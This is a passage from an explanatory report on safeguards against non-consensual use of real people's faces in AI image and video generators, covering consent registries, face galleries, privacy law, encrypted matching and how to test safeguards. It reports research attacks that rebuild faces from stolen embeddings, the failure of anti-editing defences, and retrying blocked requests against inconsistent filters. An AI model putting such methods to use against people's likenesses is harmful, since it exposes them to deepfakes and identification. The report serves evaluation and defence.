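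BytePlus appears to combine the two for some customers. According to Yingtu AI's second-hand account, the customer creates an authorisation invitation, the actor confirms it and passes a check, and only then can the customer upload material for approval. If the invitation states the purpose clearly, BytePlus would have good evidence of both the actor's identity and agreement.

China already has a market in such permissions. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes platforms on which people upload photographs, verify their identity and sign an agreement on how others may use their faces. They can set a price and choose the types of content. An ordinary person's face can cost about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video, and some professional actors ask for 10,000 yuan.

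A video generator could enforce an agreement like this if the terms were machine-readable. The customer would supply a licence number, and the service would retrieve the licensed person's reference picture, compare it with the upload and check the request against the permitted uses. The face comparison would again be one-to-one, so a registry could work without searching everybody's faces. A ban on alcohol advertisements would be fairly easy to apply automatically, but a promise not to make the person look foolish would lead to disputes about what counts as foolish.

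A registry would also have to handle withdrawal of consent. APIYI tells customers that asset IDs never expire and that they can delete assets with a key created in their own account, so an actor who changes her mind may have to depend on the producer to remove her face. APIYI also advises customers to download each finished video promptly because the link lasts only 24 hours. Withdrawing permission can prevent new videos but can't recover those already downloaded. Producers, however, would hesitate to build a series around a face that its owner could remove halfway through. A fixed term with agreed reasons for ending it early would probably suit both sides better than permanent permission or withdrawal at will.

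Some people will refuse to verify. Xiao Lin, a 25-year-old whom Li interviewed, considered licensing her face but decided against it because of security concerns. The visual effects producer expects actors to object too, because they would have to leave their facial data with a company they don't know.

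## What do identity checks cost in privacy?

A consent check like ByteDance's collects a face only from the person who takes it, but a service would need everyone's face to protect everyone's likeness by matching. The colleague in the office photograph might then be safer from strangers with image generators, but a company she has never dealt with would hold a record that could identify her in other pictures.

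### Four possible galleries

| Gallery | Who gets protection | What the service holds | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Famous people | Embeddings made from published photographs | Small, since their faces are already public |
| People who opt in | Those who enrol | A reference face, often with a name and ID | Theft or reuse of faces linked to names |
| People who opt out of being depicted | Those who object | A reference face for each objector | The same, plus a list of people with something to fear |
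| The whole population | Nearly everyone | A face and an identity for each person | The operator can name almost any stranger |

Opt-in and opt-out galleries have different defaults but need much the same data. People join YouTube's likeness detection to get alerts, and they would join an opt-out list to stop a generator from drawing them. Both need a reference image, so a woman who wants nothing to do with image generators must first give a picture of her face to a company that runs one. The list can also reveal why people joined it. If many enrol because someone has made sexual deepfakes of them, anyone who steals the list could use it to find victims.

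A gallery of the whole population would also be bad at telling real people from invented faces, because each invented face would match thousands of people by chance, as calculated earlier. Storage would not be an obstacle to building one. An embedding of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so a million people need roughly two gigabytes and everyone alive needs about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

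A service also has to scan people who aren't in its gallery, whichever gallery it chooses. YouTube computes data for every face in a new video, including children's, and says it immediately discards whatever doesn't match an enrolled person. It also says the tool can't identify anyone else, which is true only because no one else is enrolled. If YouTube enrolled more people, the same scan would identify them too.

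### Turning an embedding back into a face

A service can delete an enrolled person's photograph and keep only the embedding, which engineers often call a template. This removes details such as the background and clothes, but it doesn't make the record anonymous. A thief could compare a stolen template with photographs from social media until one matched, or try to reconstruct the face from the template.

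*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) uses an existing image generator that generates a face from one particular recognition model's embedding. A small trained network converts other models' embeddings into that format. The attacker needs a stolen embedding and a way to run photographs through the model that produced it, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. Once the network is trained, reconstructing a face takes 2.6 seconds.

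The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 celebrity photographs that the network had never seen, generating five faces from each embedding. Four other recognition models judged whether the generated faces showed the original person. For embeddings from a standard model, these four models accepted 83.7% on average, with a range from 65.7% to 99.2%. Four systems designed to preserve privacy did little to stop the attack, which had average success rates between 67.6% and 84.4% against them. Even when the attacker had less than 30% of the numbers in an embedding, about a third of the generated faces passed one model's test. These results used a fairly loose false match rate of 1%. Success fell to 63.3% with smaller, everyday photographs.

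A thief may not know which recognition model produced a stolen template. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an attack to reconstruct faces from the templates of five models. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the reconstructed faces matched the original photographs 88% to 99% of the time for those five models, and 25% to 37% of the time for six models not used in training. Earlier attacks did no better than chance on templates from models they weren't trained on.

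Matching a different photograph of the same person was harder, with success rates of 41% to 57% for familiar models and 15% to 17% for unfamiliar ones. Keeping the model secret therefore helps, but a thief with a million templates could still reconstruct many usable faces. The victims can't change their faces as they would a leaked password, and the thief could feed the reconstructions to an image generator, which many victims had enrolled to prevent.

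### The dispute over YouTube's enrolment data

YouTube keeps each enrolled person's selfie video, full legal name and face template for up to three years after they last sign in. It deletes them if the person leaves the programme. Details from the government ID go into a separate payments profile.

In December 2025, CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* reported that sign-up for the tool was tied to Google's general privacy policy, which allows Google to use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models". YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. It said it would review the wording of the sign-up form but not change the underlying policy.

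Dan Neely and Luke Arrigoni, who run the likeness-protection companies Vermillio and Loti, told CNBC that they wouldn't currently recommend YouTube's tool to their clients. Arrigoni warned that someone could use a face linked to a real name to make a more convincing fake. Both men sell alternatives, so they had a commercial reason to criticise the tool. Still, a company's promise about how it uses data is less reassuring when its general policy seems to permit broader use.

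According to YouTube's current help page, enrolled people can let YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve its likeness detection models, and can later withdraw that permission. YouTube says it won't use the enrolment data to train Google's generative models without consent. In May 2026, Biometric Update still described the wider privacy policy as a source of concern.

Recordings that people make for YouTube avatars come under different terms. YouTube says it doesn't train its generative models on them "except to address abuse or harm". A developer may well need examples to prevent abuse, but the exception is broad enough that users can't easily predict what it covers.

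Privacy advocates warn that YouTube's likeness detection system could normalise giving biometric data to large platforms (Malwarebytes, 2026, *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*). The system has also grown. YouTube added voice matching in September (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*), and by November the system could block matching videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). TikTok has been testing a similar tool (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

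Each step makes the tool more useful to the people who enrol, but blocking also makes mistakes more harmful to everybody else. A false match, which used to waste a reviewer's time, can now take down a stranger's video. YouTube lets uploaders dispute a block on four grounds, and a blocked video doesn't count as a strike against the channel (Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). YouTube gave CNBC no accuracy figures.

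### The law on scanning somebody else's photograph

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and most services would have to rely on explicit consent. A user who uploads a colleague's photograph can't give that consent for her. Checking whether the picture shows a realistic adult is therefore much easier for a service to justify than comparing her face with a gallery of known faces.

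It is less clear how Article 9 applies to people who are scanned but not matched. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, discussed a close parallel in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. A hotel's cameras look for VIP guests who have agreed to face recognition, and the board considered this unlawful unless all the other guests the cameras scan have agreed too. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else. Legitimate interests can justify ordinary data processing but aren't an Article 9 exception. YouTube's position therefore seems to depend on the idea that scanning and discarding a stranger's face isn't biometric identification, which is hard to reconcile with the board's view of the hotel.

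Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The company must delete the data within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, which may be why YouTube chose the same period.

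In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a US federal appeals court accepted that the Illinois law can protect people who don't use a service. Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook had scanned them to suggest whom to tag. The court ruled against him because it found that Facebook's "face signatures" couldn't identify him, based partly on evidence that nobody could reverse-engineer them. The reconstruction experiments make that argument harder to apply to embeddings in general. A service that kept the colleague's embedding, or linked it to her name, would also have a weaker defence than Facebook did.

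The EU's AI Act affects how a company builds its gallery more than how it scans an upload. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way, from billions of online photographs. The ban rules out the cheapest way to build a gallery of the whole population. It probably allows a company to collect photographs of a chosen list of politicians, because that is targeted, though the GDPR still applies. The ban also doesn't stop a service from scanning a picture that a user uploads.

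American federal law has no equivalent ban. Levendowski (2022) argues in *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* that copyright could fill part of the gap, because face surveillance companies copy people's profile pictures without permission.

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One proposed exception to Article 9 would allow biometric identity checks if the data and the means of verification stay under the sole control of the person being checked, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed this exception but opposed narrowing the definition of personal data (Lexgo). They also want services to use less intrusive checks where reasonable (Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm). The exception could help the colleague confirm her own identity from her phone, but it wouldn't authorise a central gallery.

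None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

### How a service can hold less

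Several designs reduce the damage from theft or misuse, but all of them leave the operator with some information and some blind spots.

| Design | What the operator still learns | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a device | The result that the device reports | A false result from a device under a dishonest user's control |
| Protected templates | The uploaded face and who matched | Anyone not enrolled |
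| Encrypted matching (IDFace) | The uploaded face and who matched | Anyone not enrolled |
| Short retention | Who matched at the time of the scan | Past uploads showing someone who enrols later |
| Perceptual hashes | That an upload resembles a listed image | A new image of the same person |

To check consent on a device, the phone of the person in a portrait could compare her live face with the portrait and send the service only a signed yes or no. This works well because she wants the answer to be right. Searching a gallery of known faces on the uploader's phone works badly, because a dishonest uploader wants the search to fail and the service would have to send its gallery to everyone's device.

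A service can protect each face template by scrambling it with a secret that belongs to one person. If someone steals the template, the service can cancel it and make another from the same face. Han and colleagues attacked three such schemes. Depending on the model used to judge the result, they succeeded 5.6% to 50.3% of the time against PolyProtect, 7.8% to 79.4% against SlerpFace and 54.7% to 82.1% against MLP-Hash. They used the same secret for everyone in the MLP-Hash test, so separate secrets should give better protection. But separate secrets make it awkward to search a large database for an unidentified face, because the service has to try each person's secret in turn.

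A service that discards unmatched faces quickly has much less data to steal, but a woman who enrols after finding one deepfake of herself gets no help in finding older ones. YouTube searches only new videos, so she would have to report the older ones there herself.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from a picture's visual pattern, so a resized or compressed copy gets nearly the same code. Meta's PDQ produces a 256-bit code, and its recommended setting treats two pictures as copies if no more than 31 bits differ. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults compute the hash of an intimate image on their own device and share only the hash with participating platforms, which need neither the image nor the victim's face. This can stop people from reposting a known fake, but it doesn't catch a new fake of the same person, which has a different hash.

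### Searching a million encrypted faces

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of a and b, the computer can combine them into E(a + b). Multiplication is much slower than addition, so *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) presents a face search that needs only addition and subtraction. The search changes the numbers with the largest absolute values in each embedding to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0.

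Here is a miniature version with three numbers per face. Ana's template is (1, 0, −1), Ben's is (0, 1, 1), and the service stores both in encrypted form. An uploaded photograph gives (1, 0, −1), so the score for each person is their first number minus their third:

Ana: E(1) − E(−1) = E(2)

Ben: E(0) − E(1) = E(−1)

The server with the gallery calculates these scores but cannot decrypt them. A separate key server decrypts them. If the highest score passes the threshold, the key server sends the gallery server the identity of the person with that score, in this case Ana.

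The real system uses 512 numbers per face and keeps 341 of them in each stored template. The operator can keep fewer numbers for the uploaded face to speed up the search. Kim and colleagues timed searches of a million templates on an eight-core desktop processor and measured accuracy separately on a standard set of photographs.

| | Search time | Storage | Enrolled people found, at a 1% false positive rate |
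|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 63 ms | 2 GB | 96.4% |
| IDFace, 63 numbers kept | 126 ms | 4.1 GB | 95.2% |
| IDFace, 127 numbers kept | 232 ms | 4.7 GB | 95.7% |
| IDFace, 341 numbers kept | 753 ms | 6.6 GB | 96.0% |

A service that checked ten million faces a day would need about 15 such computers for the fastest encrypted search and 8 for an unencrypted one. Encrypted search used to be much slower. In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), comparing one pair of encrypted templates took 0.01 seconds, so a million comparisons would have taken nearly three hours.

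With overhead this low, a large company has little excuse for leaving its gallery unencrypted. But IDFace protects only the enrolled people, and only while the key stays safe. The gallery server still receives the colleague's uploaded face unencrypted. If one company runs both servers, someone might gain access to both as an employee or through a court order. Even with encryption, the service needs a legal basis under the GDPR because it processes her face to look for a match.

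*Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that encrypts the uploaded face as well. It searched about 65,000 templates in under a second on one graphics processor, and about 524,000 on a cluster of up to eight. These times exclude encryption on the user's side and network transfer.

In this system, the device that sends the query holds the only decryption key, and the gallery is encrypted for that device. If the device's owner and the server operator worked together, they could decrypt every template. Serving many users would require a shared key or a separate encrypted copy of the gallery for each user. If only the uploader's device can read the result, the operator learns nothing about the colleague, but it also can't tell whether to refuse the request.

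### Is the protection worth the cost?

Supporters of biometric matching can cite Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor with more than 14 million YouTube subscribers. He told CNBC that he uses likeness detection to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. He first saw a fake of himself on TikTok, selling a "miracle" supplement. Finding such videos by hand would be impractical, and a false medical claim under his name could hurt somebody. His face already appears in many hours of public video, so a face template reveals little more about him. Enrolling seems proportionate for someone in his position, and YouTube limits other people's loss of privacy by discarding their scans.

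Critics reply that the other people never agreed to the scan and get nothing in return. They also bear many of the errors. False match rates can be far higher for some demographic groups, so people in those groups are more likely to have an innocent video flagged as a fake of someone else. Once a company scans every upload, it can use the system for another purpose by changing the list of faces, or a government can require it to. The company's current promises offer limited protection against that.

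Both arguments are reasonable, but their strength depends on the gallery. An encrypted opt-in gallery, with prompt deletion and a quick way to dispute a match, is a fair trade-off for people whom impersonators often target. The case for going further is weaker than it looks, because a service can refuse the worst requests without searching a gallery, and a match wouldn't show whether the colleague had agreed to a harmless-looking edit.

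## How could a likeness safeguard be tested?

Whether a gallery or a consent check justifies the loss of privacy depends partly on how well it works. A single accuracy figure can't measure that, because a likeness safeguard can fail to protect the people in the pictures or wrongly block the people making them.

### What to count

A useful test would report three kinds of mistake separately: allowing the likeness of a real person who never consented, blocking a synthetic face, and blocking someone who agreed to appear. The last two mistakes both annoy customers, but they need different fixes. More accurate face recognition would let more synthetic faces through, but an artist licensed to depict a real person would still need a way to show the licence.

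Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 1% of them depict someone without consent. Its check catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. That means it catches 9,500 abusive requests, misses 500 and wrongly blocks 19,800 acceptable ones, so only about a third of its blocks are correct.

If s is the share of abusive requests, c the share of those that the check catches, and w the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly blocks, then

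share of blocks that are correct = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × w)

The result changes enormously with s, even though the check itself stays the same.

| Abusive requests | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32.4% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 84.1% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 97.9% |

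If a developer tested this check on an even mix of abusive and acceptable requests, 98% of its blocks could be correct, yet most of its blocks could be wrong in practice, when abusive requests are much rarer. OpenAI also used a roughly even mix to test its upload classifier. If 1% of requests were abusive, w, the share of acceptable requests wrongly blocked, would have to fall to about 0.1% before nine blocks in ten were correct. To be 95% confident that w was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 acceptable requests without a single wrong block.

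A low share of correct blocks may still be tolerable if the harm prevented is serious. Wrongly refusing two customers for every sexual deepfake prevented seems acceptable, but the same ratio would be hard to defend for blocking edits that only change a real person's coat.

Misses are harder to count than wrong blocks. In the example, the service approves 970,700 requests, so a random sample of 10,000 approvals would contain about five misses. Reviewers might not recognise them, because the pictures don't show whether anyone consented. Testers therefore need to submit requests for which they already know the right answer.

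### What an average can hide

Suppose that 900,000 of the 990,000 acceptable requests show invented characters and 90,000 show people who agreed. If the check blocks 1% of the first group and 12% of the second, it wrongly blocks 19,800 requests, or 2% overall. The company might be satisfied with that average, but a 12% rate would be far too high for people trying to use their own faces.

The 95% catch rate has the same weakness. In a test with 9,000 public figures and 1,000 private people, a check could score 95% overall by catching 99% of the public figures but only 59% of the private people. With the 4chan study's mix of celebrities and other targets, the same check would catch about 77%.

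Testers should also report results separately for each demographic group, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If a check wrongly blocks two of 100 acceptable requests from one group, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Testers should publish the counts along with the percentages so that readers can see when an apparent difference might be due to chance.

### The problem of test subjects

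The most direct way to measure how often a safeguard misses is to request harmful pictures of real people without their consent. That would harm those people in the way the safeguard is meant to prevent, so researchers often use invented people instead.

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, tested a way for people to protect their photographs before posting them. When an image editor reuses a photograph, it computes attention weights A, which set how much each part of the new picture draws on each part of the old one. VETO makes small changes to the photograph's pixels that increase the entropy of these weights:

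H = −Σ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Entropy rises as the weights spread out, so the editor can no longer pick out the details it needs, such as those of a face.

The accompanying benchmark has 300 editing tasks, divided equally between general edits, defamation and graphic violence. All the people in it are synthetic, so researchers can study damage to reputations without involving anyone real. On FLUX.2, an open-weight editor, VETO cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3.3%, as judged by an AI model. But after compression and resizing similar to what social media sites do, even a hardened version of VETO only reduced the success rate to 55% of its unprotected level.

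Half the tasks change something within the original scene, and half move the subject into a new one. At one setting, an older protection method called DeContext let 10% of edits within the original scene succeed on a second editor, but 32% of edits that created a new scene. A test with only edits within the original scene would have made DeContext look much safer than it was.

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) used 648 synthetic adults to test similar defences against nudification. They rule out using real people, even with informed consent, because the procedure could still harm the person shown. They gave each result separate scores for how sexualised, natural-looking and recognisable it was. In one test, PhotoGuard would have counted as a success on recognisability alone, because it reduced the pictures' similarity to the original face from 0.60 to 0.10, but it left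 them slightly more sexualised than no defence did.

The benchmark also showed that earlier tests made the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows exactly which area the attacker will edit. Under that assumption, a defence called AdvPaint scored 0.951 out of 1 for preventing sexualised results. When the attacker edited a larger area, the score fell as low as 0.283.

Synthetic subjects are good enough for these experiments, which test whether a harmful edit succeeds. They can't show whether a safeguard treats real and synthetic people differently, because the experiments include no real people for comparison. If a service tested its likeness check on such a benchmark, the check would get a perfect score for blocking every realistic face and zero for correctly recognising every invented person and letting them all through.

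### Adding real people

Testers could make the missing comparison with consenting volunteers, at least for harmless edits. Suppose a woman who isn't in any gallery agrees to take part, and the service receives four requests to give the person pictured a new coat. A stranger with no permission submits the first two, one with her photograph and one with a new AI-generated portrait of her. She submits the third herself, using the same photograph, and verifies her consent. The fourth uses an invented face of about the same age. The service should block the stranger's two requests and allow the others.

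Even with flawless software, each of the simple rules below gets at least one case wrong.

| Rule | Her photograph, no consent | Generated portrait of her, no consent | Her photograph, verified consent | Invented face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block every realistic face | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Block photographs, allow generated faces | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Block faces in a celebrity gallery | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
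| Require verified consent for every realistic face | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The pictures should have the same size, lighting and compression, or a detector might tell them apart by something unrelated to the person. The volunteer's lack of consent would be staged, as it was in the Reuters tests of Grok. That's acceptable, because the test measures how the service responds to the evidence it has.

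Adding licensed images of professional models would let testers use actual contracts to check whether a service accepts a valid licence for an advertisement, but refuses it after it expires or when a user wants a political video. The licence would have to cover this testing explicitly, since a model who agreed to appear in a brochure hasn't agreed to have AI systems alter her face.

Held-out identities are people whose pictures the developers never used to train the system or set its thresholds. Testers have to split the data by person, because a system that has learned someone's face from one photograph may do unusually well on another. They should hold out some image generators for the same reason. Testers can easily run out of unseen people, as FaceKit's developers did.

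### What existing tests cover

SafeGen-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Mai and colleagues, tests systems that make video from a picture and a written prompt. It combines pictures and prompts that are harmless separately but likely to produce something malicious together, like the office portrait and the empty bottle. Three of its ten categories (celebrity, privacy and sexual content) are directly relevant to likeness policies. Such a benchmark can show whether a generator produces forbidden videos. To also measure how often legitimate requests are wrongly blocked, it would need matching requests from people who have permission to use the likeness.

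In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026), the largest audit of face-swap apps, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let users combine any two pictures. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone. They found no technical safeguard in 70% of the apps (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's).

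Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that 109 apps allowed the swaps and 16 refused some attempts but not others. That leaves 30 that refused every time. Four pairs per app are too few to show whether the 16 inconsistent apps were responding to skin tone, sex or some incidental feature of the picture.

When an app returned a vague error, the researchers repeated the swap with clothed pictures. If that worked, they counted the earlier failure as a refusal, and if it didn't, they excluded the app as broken. Google Flow's critics could use the same method by changing one thing at a time until a blocked character passes.

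The 70% figure is strong evidence that many ordinary-looking apps lack a basic filter, especially since the researchers did not try to get around any safeguards. But it concerns nudity, so an app could pass the test by refusing all nude pictures and still let anyone put a colleague's face in an advertisement.

### Three criteria from medical imaging

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (Koeken, Ziller and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria for privacy filters, which are meant to remove synthetic medical images that reveal a real patient. The criteria also apply to faces, but the paper's error rates don't, because they come from chest X-rays.

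| Criterion | For a privacy filter | For a likeness safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Flags images with information from patients in the training data | Blocks real people shown without consent |
| Specificity | Passes images of patients outside the training data | Allows invented and consenting people |
| Consistency | Gives the same answer whatever random seed the developers trained it with | Gives the same answer to the same request |

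The filter had an AUC, the usual measure, of 0.9993 on held-out data. One version flagged 88.5% of new X-rays from patients in the training set, but it also flagged 84.3% of X-rays from patients who weren't, so it was flagging most X-rays either way. When it could compare each X-ray only with others from the same patient, it flagged 59.8%. Many of the apparent successes were matches to the wrong person, much like the phantom leakage in studies of synthetic faces.

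To measure consistency, they trained ten copies of the filter with different random seeds and ran them on the same 100,000 synthetic X-rays. All ten agreed on fewer than half of the images.

Inconsistency also helps abusers, who can retry a blocked request until it gets through, as they can with a liveness check. Retrying doesn't help if the safeguard always gives the same result for the same request. A test that submits each request only once can't show whether misses are random or consistent. Repeating the test after every update would also catch the problem Flow's users complained about, where a character that passed one week is blocked the next.

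### Testing for intimate images

The most harmful requests are the hardest to test lawfully. In England and Wales, asking for an intimate image of someone who hasn't consented can itself be an offence, so a company could still break the law even if it switched off the generator and only recorded whether its filter would have blocked the request. In a House of Lords debate, the government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

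The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for authorised people who test whether technology can produce prohibited material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explains that the government first planned the defence for child sexual abuse material, then extended it to NCII and extreme pornography. The defence covers creating, requesting and sharing intimate images. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and ministers can suspend or withdraw it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers.

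Ministers have been able to make the regulations since 29 June 2026, but in November Mai and colleagues reported that the government had still not put the defence into operation, so testers can't yet rely on it. The Act's list of covered offences also omits the new offence concerning tools made to generate intimate images of adults. Ministers can add to the list, and may need to add this offence so that testers can keep such tools.

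The United States has no equivalent defence. Federal law prohibits publishing non-consensual intimate imagery but not creating or possessing it, so a private test with adult subjects might not break federal law, but state laws vary.

A legal defence also doesn't give the person in the picture a say. For most purposes, it would be better to test the parts separately, using volunteers for harmless edits that require consent and synthetic adults for sexual ones. However, success on these substitutes may not carry over to real material. Mai and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that authorised organisations repeat such tests on real material. That could be justified for a few final checks, particularly with material that investigators already hold.

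### Audits, appeals and thresholds

Outsiders can test a service without its permission. Besides the face-swap audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* tested dozens of apps, many of which appeared in app-store searches for words like "nudify". But outsiders usually see only whether a request succeeded, and OpenAI's published safety figures don't separate real people from invented ones. An independent auditor with access to a company's records could see which check blocked a request, estimate the share of abusive requests and compare results for different groups.

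The auditor should keep the test faces secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise a company could add the volunteers to its gallery, pass the audit and protect nobody else.

Appeals would help people wrongly blocked by a check and provide evidence about its mistakes. Someone who wants to use their own face could take a liveness check. The creator of an invented character can't prove that nobody looks like it, but could supply the prompts and source pictures. In the million-request example, if a tenth of blocked users appealed and each case took two minutes, reviewers would need about 98 hours. A large company could staff that, though difficult cases would take longer.

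Successful appeals are a poor estimate of how many blocks were wrong, because many people give up or don't know they can appeal. Appeals also don't reveal when the safeguard fails to block a picture of a real person. The person depicted has no decision to appeal and may never learn of the picture, so they need a separate way to report it and have it removed.

Companies could also publish their thresholds, but the error rates at those thresholds, for each kind of person and each kind of mistake, would be much more informative than a similarity score alone. Mai and colleagues warn that describing the signals a detector relies on could make it easier to evade. Publishing error rates would help abusers less, and companies could share details of the signals with an auditor in confidence.

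Auditors who find a weakness also have to decide whom to tell. In computer security, researchers usually warn the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing. This could work for a company that wants its safeguard to succeed, but it won't work for a nudification service, which profits from the weakness and could use the warning to avoid detection.
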